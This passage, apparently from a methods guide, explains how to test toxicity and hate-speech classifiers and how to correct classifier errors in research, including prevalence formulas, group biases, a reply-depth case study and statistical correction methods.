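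The tests are most informative in pairs. SiftNinja missed 95% of the direct threats and flagged little of anything, so its good results on negation don't show that it can handle it. Perspective flagged every threat, but also nearly every sentence that said a group *didn't* deserve to die. Its results on swearing show that it wasn't just matching rude words, so its problem was narrower than simple keyword matching.

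A perfect score on direct threats is also weaker evidence than 133 correct answers would suggest, because the 133 sentences appear to be 19 templates with seven group names each. With 19 independent successes out of 19, the true success rate could still be as low as about 82%. These sentences also only threaten groups. HateCheck includes "I will hurt you" but labels it as not hate speech, so anyone who wants to detect threats in general has to reverse that label before using the test.

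One of the two BERT models classified only 35% of sentences about women correctly, compared with about 70% for each other group. The other did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The models had the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training data. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples of the kinds a model fails on, but warn that this could introduce new biases. They also stress that passing a test shows only the absence of one weakness, and that their tests should supplement real-world test data.

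*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages, but omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents of the English ones. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses the 36,582 cases from Multilingual HateCheck to test a general-purpose chatbot. GPT-HateCheck replaces most of the stiff template sentences with more natural ones written by GPT-3.5.

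Jin and colleagues used GPT-HateCheck to compare newer models with older ones. The average F1 over seven groups was 0.79 for HateBERT, 0.84 for Perspective and 0.95 for the larger Llama Guard 3 model. That is a big improvement, but the Llama Guard model's performance varied by group. It caught 99% of hateful posts about Muslims but only 79% of those about immigrants. When it flagged a post about Black people, it was wrong 12% of the time, compared with 1% or less for each other group. The models also often mistook anger or sadness *about* hate speech for hate, a known problem with counterspeech.

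General-purpose models have improved considerably since 2024, and the failures of 2020 are poor evidence of how they perform. But HateCheck has been public for six years, so a new model's training data may well include its sentences. Users can get a fairer test of the model and prompt they plan to use by writing 50 new pairs in the same style, such as "I'll burn your house down" and "I'm scared he'll burn my house down".

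### Other datasets, languages and constructs

A classifier can pass all of these tests and still fail on the texts a user cares about. *HateDay* (2024) tested public hate-speech models on 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022, in twelve samples covering eight languages and four countries. The models did far worse on these tweets than on the usual academic datasets, and worst in non-European languages.

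Part of any such fall comes from the rarity of hateful text. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that 0.29% of tweets are hateful and 0.025% are violent hate speech. When the target is that rare, a model's precision drops sharply even if the model hasn't got any worse. Recall and false-positive rates don't depend on how common hate is, so researchers can compare them to find out whether the model does worse on new texts. This comparison requires many labelled tweets. At these rates, a sample of 20,000 contains about 58 hateful tweets and five violent ones, so even *HateDay* is too small to test violent hate speech in one language.

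The same insult can receive very different scores in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97. Results can also worsen within a single language, as they did when Yue ran Detoxify's original model on news comments.

Applying a classifier to a new construct as well as a new kind of text is riskier still. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Perspective could measure incivility on three American television programmes. Two people rated each of 219 excerpts of about 200 words on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

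| Programme | Average human rating (1 to 10) | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
| Hannity (Fox News) | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| NewsHour (PBS) | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Human raters found NewsHour the most civil of the three programmes, but Perspective gave Maddow's show a lower toxicity score. Human ratings and Perspective scores correlated at 0.51 for excerpts and 0.29 for whole transcripts, while correlations between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.65 to 0.86. Because the researchers picked many excerpts for being especially civil or uncivil, the averages don't describe the programmes in general. If anything, that selection should have made the excerpts easier for Perspective to score.

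Sarcasm was one reason Perspective's scores differed from human ratings. Three mocking passages from Maddow's show got human ratings of 7.5 or more but Perspective scores of 0.15 or less. The other reason was ordinary news vocabulary. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into neutral sentences such as "We wrote ___ on the page". Some inoffensive words, including "Muslim", "killed" and "brain", raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher. Another 325, including "Republican", "president" and "you", raised scores slightly.

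A character limit may be another, simpler reason. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation didn't mention. A 200-word excerpt has more than 1,000 characters, so if the limit already applied when Hede and colleagues ran their test, more than half of each excerpt had no effect on its score.

Political scientists have had similar trouble with tweets. Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility, and its F1 never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. The lowest possible threshold flags every tweet, which gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π) if a share π of the tweets is uncivil. This reaches 0.33 when π is 0.2, so at most about a fifth of the tweets can have been uncivil. If the share was close to that, Perspective was hardly better than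 flagging every tweet. The result doesn't show whether the problem was the unfamiliar kind of text or the difference between toxicity and incivility. A researcher could separate these by having people label some of the same tweets for toxicity.

### Agreement between classifiers

Many researchers check their classifier's results against a second classifier's instead of collecting human labels. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) did this for 5 million American political tweets in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with each tweet's highest category score from OpenAI's moderation service.

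The 0.85 correlation isn't independent support, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels. If Jigsaw's annotators rated some dialect too harshly, both classifiers probably do too, and this shared error raises the correlation. The 0.72 correlation is better evidence, since OpenAI built its service separately and for somewhat different categories.

If two classifiers measure the same thing and make independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with that thing. A correlation of 0.72 could therefore come from two classifiers that each correlate at 0.85 with what they measure, because 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. But both could be measuring swearing. Two good detectors of rude words would also agree closely on political tweets, and both would miss the sarcasm that Hede and colleagues found. Correlation also ignores differences in scale. Perspective's average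 score for these tweets was 0.19 and Detoxify's was 0.11, so the same threshold could flag quite different numbers of tweets.

A low correlation between two classifiers' scores is more useful than a high one, because it shows that the classifiers can't both be good measures of the same construct.

### An order for 500 fresh labels

A user who can collect 500 new labels should first run the tests that need none, and stop as soon as a result rules out the classifier.

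1. **Run the functional and identity-word tests.** The sentences already have labels, though the user has to change any that don't fit their construct. A failure matters if that kind of sentence is common in the user's data. Someone studying anti-racist activists can reject a model that flags counterspeech without labelling anything.

2. **Spend 250 labels across the score range.** Take 25 of the user's own texts from each tenth of the range and have people label them without seeing the scores. This is enough to find a large error, such as texts scored 0.7 being toxic only a fifth of the time. When estimating precision or recall, weight each tenth by its share of the full dataset.

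3. **Spend 50 labels on second opinions.** Have another person label 50 of the same texts. If the two people hardly agree, a poor result in the previous step may be the fault of the codebook, and the user should fix that before blaming the classifier.

4. **Spend 200 labels on the comparison that matters most.** For a study of two dialects or two parties, this means 100 random texts from each, with annotators who know the dialect where that is relevant. A gap as wide as 46% against 9% in false-positive rates would be unmistakable. A gap of 5% against 2% would not, and finding it reliably would take nearly 600 harmless texts per group.

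5. **Compare with another classifier last.** Choose one trained on different labels, run both on the whole dataset, and read the texts on which they disagree most. This can turn up a kind of error that nobody thought to test for, but agreement shouldn't rescue a classifier that did badly against people.

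## How classifier errors change research findings

A classifier that passes these tests still makes mistakes, which affect whatever a researcher calculates from its flags. The simplest calculation is the share of comments that are toxic.

### Correcting a share

Let θ be the true share of toxic comments. The classifier flags some of the toxic comments (TPR, its true-positive rate or recall) and some of the harmless ones (FPR, its false-positive rate), so

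flag rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a classifier with 80% recall and a 3% false positive rate flags 5% of comments, the true share of offensive comments is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%, about half the share flagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

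The error rates have to be estimated from labelled texts, and small mistakes in them can change the corrected share a lot. If the 3% was estimated from 500 harmless comments, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 4.5%, and the true share could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

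When content is rare, false positives distort estimates of its prevalence far more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% produces an estimate of 0.19%, 90% too high. Pinterest therefore designs its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

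Researchers often apply last year's error rates to this year's comments. Suppose that 5% of comments were toxic last year, and that the classifier in the example flagged 6.9%. This year it flags 10%. If its error rates haven't changed, the formula gives a true share of 9.1%. If instead the same percentages of flagged and unflagged comments are toxic as last year (58% and 1.1%), the true share is 6.8%. The first assumption suits a year in which people wrote more of the usual insults, while the second suits a year with more swearing of every kind, friendly as well as hostile.

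Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show that assuming fixed error rates exaggerates any change in the scores, while assuming that a score keeps the same meaning shrinks it. The two estimates are closer when the classifier is better. Wu and Resnick had crowd workers label comments from August 2021, then used Perspective to estimate how many comments on news topics were toxic throughout 2022. The estimates were 12.93% for YouTube, 9.39% for Twitter and 7.75% for Reddit.

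### Two equally toxic groups

Even when nothing changes over time, comparisons between groups can be misleading if the classifier produces more false positives for one group, perhaps because of its dialect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all comments | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| False flags, as a share of all comments | 1.9% | 5.7% |
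| Toxicity the classifier reports | 5.9% | 9.7% |

Group B looks 64% more toxic than group A, even though the two groups are equally toxic. Collecting more comments makes this worse in a way, since it narrows the confidence interval around the false difference.

Correcting both groups with the same error rates widens the false gap between them. With the average false-positive rate of 4%, the formula gives 2.5% for group A and 7.5% for group B, so the gap grows from 3.8 to 5 points. The formula gives the correct 5% for both groups only when it uses each group's own error rates.

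Published studies don't always have those separate rates. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) used one classifier to find political comments on Reddit and Perspective to score their toxicity. The researchers calibrated the first classifier separately for political and non-political forums because the same score meant different things in the two. They had too little data to do this for Perspective, and they say they don't know whether its errors differ between the forums. Their finding that political discussion is less toxic in non-political forums therefore depends on the untested assumption that the errors are similar in both.

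### Random and systematic error

In a comparison of groups, errors are random if the classifier has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every group, and systematic if it doesn't. With random error, every group's flag rate follows the same formula, so subtracting one from another gives

reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If a classifier catches 80% of offensive texts and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, a true difference of 4 percentage points between two groups appears as 3.1. Because of this shrinkage, many researchers believe that classifier error can only weaken a finding, so a significant result is safe.

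The example of the two groups contradicts this belief for systematic errors, but the belief can also fail when errors are random. Suppose two forums have the same policy of deleting half of all toxic comments and nothing else. A classifier has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on both.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 10% | 50% |
| Toxic comments among those flagged | 47% | 89% |
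| Flagged comments that the forum deletes | 24% | 44% |

More of forum A's flagged comments are harmless, so a researcher who compares only flagged comments to hold toxicity constant would wrongly conclude that forum B is nearly twice as strict. A regression that includes the classifier's flags as a control variable has the same problem. The flags measure toxicity imperfectly, so the estimated effects of other variables include some of the effect of toxicity.

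TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, note that random error is reliably conservative only in simple cases, such as a linear regression with one explanatory variable. They also note that noisy measurement can make published effects too large if journals mostly publish significant results.

### A false finding and a hidden one

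TeBlunthuis and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 448,000 Civil Comments, which have human labels for toxicity and for whether a comment mentions race or ethnicity. (They call the second variable "identity disclosure", although it records whether a comment mentions an identity, not whether the writer has it.) Perspective's labels had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. But Perspective was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if it mentioned race or ethnicity, although the correlation was only 0.12.

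They then ran two regressions, each with human labels and with Perspective's.

| Regression | With human labels | With Perspective's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Do likes predict toxicity, given identity? | No detectable direct effect | A small negative effect |
| Do likes predict identity, given toxicity? | A direct relationship | No clear direct relationship |

If the human labels are right, Perspective therefore produced one false finding and hid a real one. The false effect was small, but in such a large dataset even a small bias can be statistically significant.

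TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that had used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, 19% said that misclassification might affect their results, and one study corrected for it. The sample came from earlier reviews, mostly of communication research, so other fields may differ.

Even a highly accurate classifier can make confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 95% intervals based on labels with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time.

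### Does toxicity rise as replies get deeper?

Yue tested how such errors affect well-known claims about online arguments, such as the claim that conversations become more toxic as they go on. The main data for this October 2026 study are 1.25 million Civil Comments in 270,967 reply threads, with the crowd's majority label as the standard. Yue compared seven language models and seven fine-tuned classifiers. Each classifier ran at its usual threshold and at one that flags as many comments as the crowd did, giving 14 classifier settings.

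Yue's equation for a trend, such as the change in toxicity with each level of replies, comes to

reported trend = (TPR − FPR) × true trend + F + T

F and T measure how false positives and true positives vary along the trend. F is the slope of flags against depth among harmless comments, multiplied by those comments' share of the variation in depth. If the errors are random, F and T both average zero, and the errors only shrink the trend.

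Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A classifier finds 80% of them at every depth, but it wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. Because 90% of comments are harmless, these extra false positives raise the measured toxicity rate by 0.9 percentage points per level, even though the true rate is constant. The classifier's kappa is 0.58, which is fairly ordinary.

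The table shows three real trends. The last column gives how many times as likely a reply is to be toxic if the comment above it is toxic.

| Labeller | Points per reply level | Points per doubling of thread length | Toxic replies to toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | −0.12 | +0.15 | 2.39 |
| Detoxify, threshold 0.6 | −0.04 | +0.06 | 3.44 |
| Detoxify, crowd's flag rate | +0.01 | +0.22 | 2.70 |
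| IMSYPP, usual setting | −0.81 | +0.35 | 1.72 |
| IMSYPP, crowd's flag rate | −0.50 | −0.20 | 2.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, crowd's flag rate | −0.04 | +0.24 | 1.80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own judgement | +0.93 | +1.93 | 1.80 |

None of the fine-tuned classifiers produced a substantial false rise with depth, but IMSYPP, a hate-speech classifier, greatly overestimated the slight fall. More often, the classifiers overestimated how strongly toxic replies follow toxic comments, as they did in 12 of the 14 settings.

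Some of the disagreement between Detoxify and IMSYPP came only from their thresholds. The toxic share of an article's comments rose by 0.15 percentage points with each doubling in the number of comments based on Detoxify's labels, and by 1.58 points based on IMSYPP's. At those thresholds, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of comments and IMSYPP flagged 37.3%. With thresholds at which each classifier flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the increases were 0.32 and 0.34 points, compared with 0.32 based on the crowd's own labels.

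Under the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.16 points with each level of a thread, but under the language models' labels it rises, by almost a point with Haiku and by 1.24 points with Sonnet. About 90% of each distortion comes from F. Over-flagging "you" matters here because comments that address someone are more common deep in a thread. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. When Yue rewrote "you" in the third person throughout the sample, Haiku's distortion fell by 67% and Sonnet's by 73%.

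Haiku over-flagged "you" just as strongly in comments where no annotator had found any kind of toxicity, so the models are probably not detecting hostility that the crowd missed.

Making the models flag fewer comments reduced the distortion. When they flagged comments at the same rate as the crowd, Haiku added 0.39 points per level, Sonnet added 0.49, and four of the five open models added between 0.18 and 0.26. Gemma's distortion was too small to distinguish from zero. Telling Haiku in the prompt that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased its distortion by 0.26 points, and letting it reason before answering increased it by 0.83.

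These distortions would change a study's conclusions. Yue drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and asked whether toxicity rises, falls or does neither as replies get deeper. Using Haiku's labels instead of the crowd's changed the conclusion in 70% to 100% of the samples. Using labels from two classifiers that agreed well with the crowd changed it in 10% to 23% of the samples, but both classifiers were trained partly on these annotators' labels.

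Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but usually not enough to create a false rise. More often, errors on those sites weakened real trends.

### Agreement doesn't secure the trend

Studies that validate their classifier usually report a measure of its overall agreement with human labels, such as kappa. Kappa depends only on how many comments of each kind the classifier gets wrong, not on where in the threads those comments are. Yue calculated that a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd did could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

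Those limits are worst cases, in which nearly all the errors fall where they distort the findings most. Among the programs that Yue tested, higher agreement usually went with smaller distortions, and none with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a trend or produced a false significant one. But agreement was a poor guide to choosing between similar models. Of the seven language models compared at the crowd's flag rate, the two Claude models agreed with the crowd most and also distorted the trend most.

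The usual correction for random error divides the reported trend by TPR − FPR, which also enlarges F and T. This correction raised Haiku's false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, and it widened the gap between the two equally toxic groups for the same reason.

A more informative check is to calculate the trend using only comments that people labelled harmless. Every flag on these comments is a false positive, so any trend in the flags is an error. The trend was 1.02 points per level for Haiku and at most 0.07 for Detoxify.

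### Maximum-likelihood adjustment

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend analysing the human labels alone first, since a few hundred may be enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the researcher can use the same labels to correct the classifier.

One strategy that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares is to replace the classifier's labels with human ones wherever those exist. This isn't enough, because if people have labelled 1,000 of 100,000 comments, the errors in the other 99,000 remain.

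The method that TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose, maximum-likelihood adjustment, extends the formula for a share to regressions. To study what predicts toxicity, a researcher would:

1. Have people label a random sample.
2. Specify a main model, for the chance that a comment is toxic given variables such as its likes, and an error model, for the chance of a flag given the true label and the same variables.
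3. Use the human label where there is one. For any other flagged comment, allow for both possibilities by calculating P(toxic) × TPR + P(harmless) × FPR, where the main model supplies the probabilities and the error model the rates. An unflagged comment gets one minus that sum.
4. Find the coefficients of both models that make all the observed labels and flags most likely.

The method handles systematic error by allowing the rates in the third step to differ between comments. If toxicity is an explanatory variable and not the outcome, the researcher also needs a model of how common toxicity is.

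In simulations with 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were 72% to 74% accurate, this correction was the only one tested that worked for both random and systematic error, whether the classifier measured the outcome or an explanatory variable. Its estimates stayed biased, however, when the error model left out a variable that the errors depended on. A researcher who doesn't know that the word "you" causes false positives could easily leave it out of the model. Confidence intervals could also be inaccurate when there were few labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used 10,000 labels for the Perspective example.

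### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid the error model altogether. Their method needs no assumptions about the classifier, only a random sample of human labels from the collection under study. For a share, the estimate is

flag rate in all texts + (human share − flag rate) in the labelled sample

Suppose the classifier flags 9.7% of group B's comments. In a random sample of 1,000 of those comments, people call 5.2% toxic and the classifier flags 10.1%. The corrected estimate of the share of group B's comments that people would call toxic is 9.7 + (5.2 − 10.1) = 4.8%.

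This removes the bias, but the estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In group B, the classifier mislabels 6.7% of comments, while only 5% are toxic, so the correction varies more from sample to sample than the share of comments that humans label toxic. If there are far more unlabelled comments than labelled ones, 1,000 human labels used with the classifier give only as much precision as about 730 used alone.

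*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that sets how much to rely on the classifier:

human share + λ × (flag rate in all texts − flag rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. The best weight for group B is about 0.4, which gives 5.2 + 0.4 × (9.7 − 10.1) = 5.0%. Each human label is then worth about 1.4 labels without the classifier. In group A, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes, each label is worth about 2.1.

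### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues propose design-based supervised learning, which corrects the value for each text separately. Researchers can then use the corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

1. Choose texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability π for each text. It can differ between texts but must never be zero.
2. Use the labelled texts to train a model that predicts the human label from the classifier's output and other information. Predict each text with a version that wasn't trained on it.
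3. Give each unlabelled text its prediction g. Give each labelled text g + (y − g)/π, where y is the human label.
4. Run the regression on these values.

Suppose a classifier predicts 0.3 for a comment that has a 10% chance of being selected for people to label. If it isn't selected, its value is 0.3. If it is selected and people call it toxic, its value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3. A toxic comment therefore averages 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, and the same calculation for a harmless one gives 0. Even very inaccurate predictions don't bias the result, but they do make it less precise.

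Egami and colleagues tested this on existing datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On a toxicity task, the language model's labels were right 57% of the time, and the share estimated from them was off by 35 percentage points. The uncorrected confidence intervals never contained the true share. The correction removed almost all of the bias, and the corrected intervals contained the true share 94.8% of the time. But the typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 using the 100 human labels alone, so adding labels from such an inaccurate classifier barely improved the estimate.

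Estimating a regression takes more expert labels than estimating a single proportion. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) estimated regressions with five coefficients on four datasets, including one of offensive German tweets. Both design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. With 200 or more, the design-based method was usually more accurate. On a misinformation dataset, however, it did worse than using the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

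### Choosing which texts people label

A random sample wastes labels on texts that hardly affect the estimate. When researchers estimate a trend over reply depth, comments far from the average depth affect the result most. Labelling a comment also adds little if the model can already predict its label.

Yue's method, Threadsafe, is more likely to select comments that have more influence on the trend and about which the model is more uncertain. It uses a tenth of the labels for a pilot sample and the rest in four waves, refitting the model before each wave. As in the design-based method, dividing by the selection probabilities keeps the estimate unbiased. Active inference, an earlier method, is also more likely to select influential and uncertain comments, but it estimates uncertainty from the classifier's score.

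Yue simulated thousands of studies on datasets that people had already labelled in full. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals for several trends, with the worst case in parentheses.

| Method | 250 labels | 1,000 to 8,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random human labels alone | 90% (59%) | 94% (80%) |
| PPI++ | 89% (55%) | 94% (68%) |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93% (79%) | 94% (87%) |
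| Active inference | 94% (85%) | 95% (82%) |
| Threadsafe | 95% (92%) | 95% (92%) |

The random samples did worst on trends over thread length. These trends depend heavily on a few comments in short threads, and a small sample may include hardly any toxic comments from those threads. Other researchers need to confirm Threadsafe's lead, because Yue chose its settings using the same collections of comments, though with other combinations of classifier and collection.

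Even good intervals can be too wide to settle a question. With 1,000 labels, Threadsafe's typical margin of error for the trend over depth is 0.54 points per level, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels it is 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the crowd's fall of 0.12 from no change.

### A correction can't fix the annotators

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so any skew in the annotator pool remains in the result. Additional labels from the same pool only make the estimate of that pool's opinion more precise. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the tweets were in that dialect. A perfect correction would reproduce the share of tweets that the researcher's annotators had called offensive, whether or not they knew the dialect.

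Correcting a classifier's estimates with annotators' labels could introduce a bias that the classifier didn't have. Suppose a classifier correctly estimates that 5% of comments in each of two dialects are toxic, but the annotators misread one dialect and label 8% of its comments toxic. The correction would raise the estimate for that dialect to 8% and leave the other at 5%.

The number of annotators per text also affects the findings. In Yue's data, a reply to a toxic comment is 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies if the label is the majority vote of all the annotators. With one annotator per comment, the ratio falls to 1.63 because individual mistakes weaken the association. A correction based on single labels would therefore move the estimate toward 1.63. A researcher can have a second pool of annotators label the same sample and then rerun the correction to see how much the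 choice of annotators matters.
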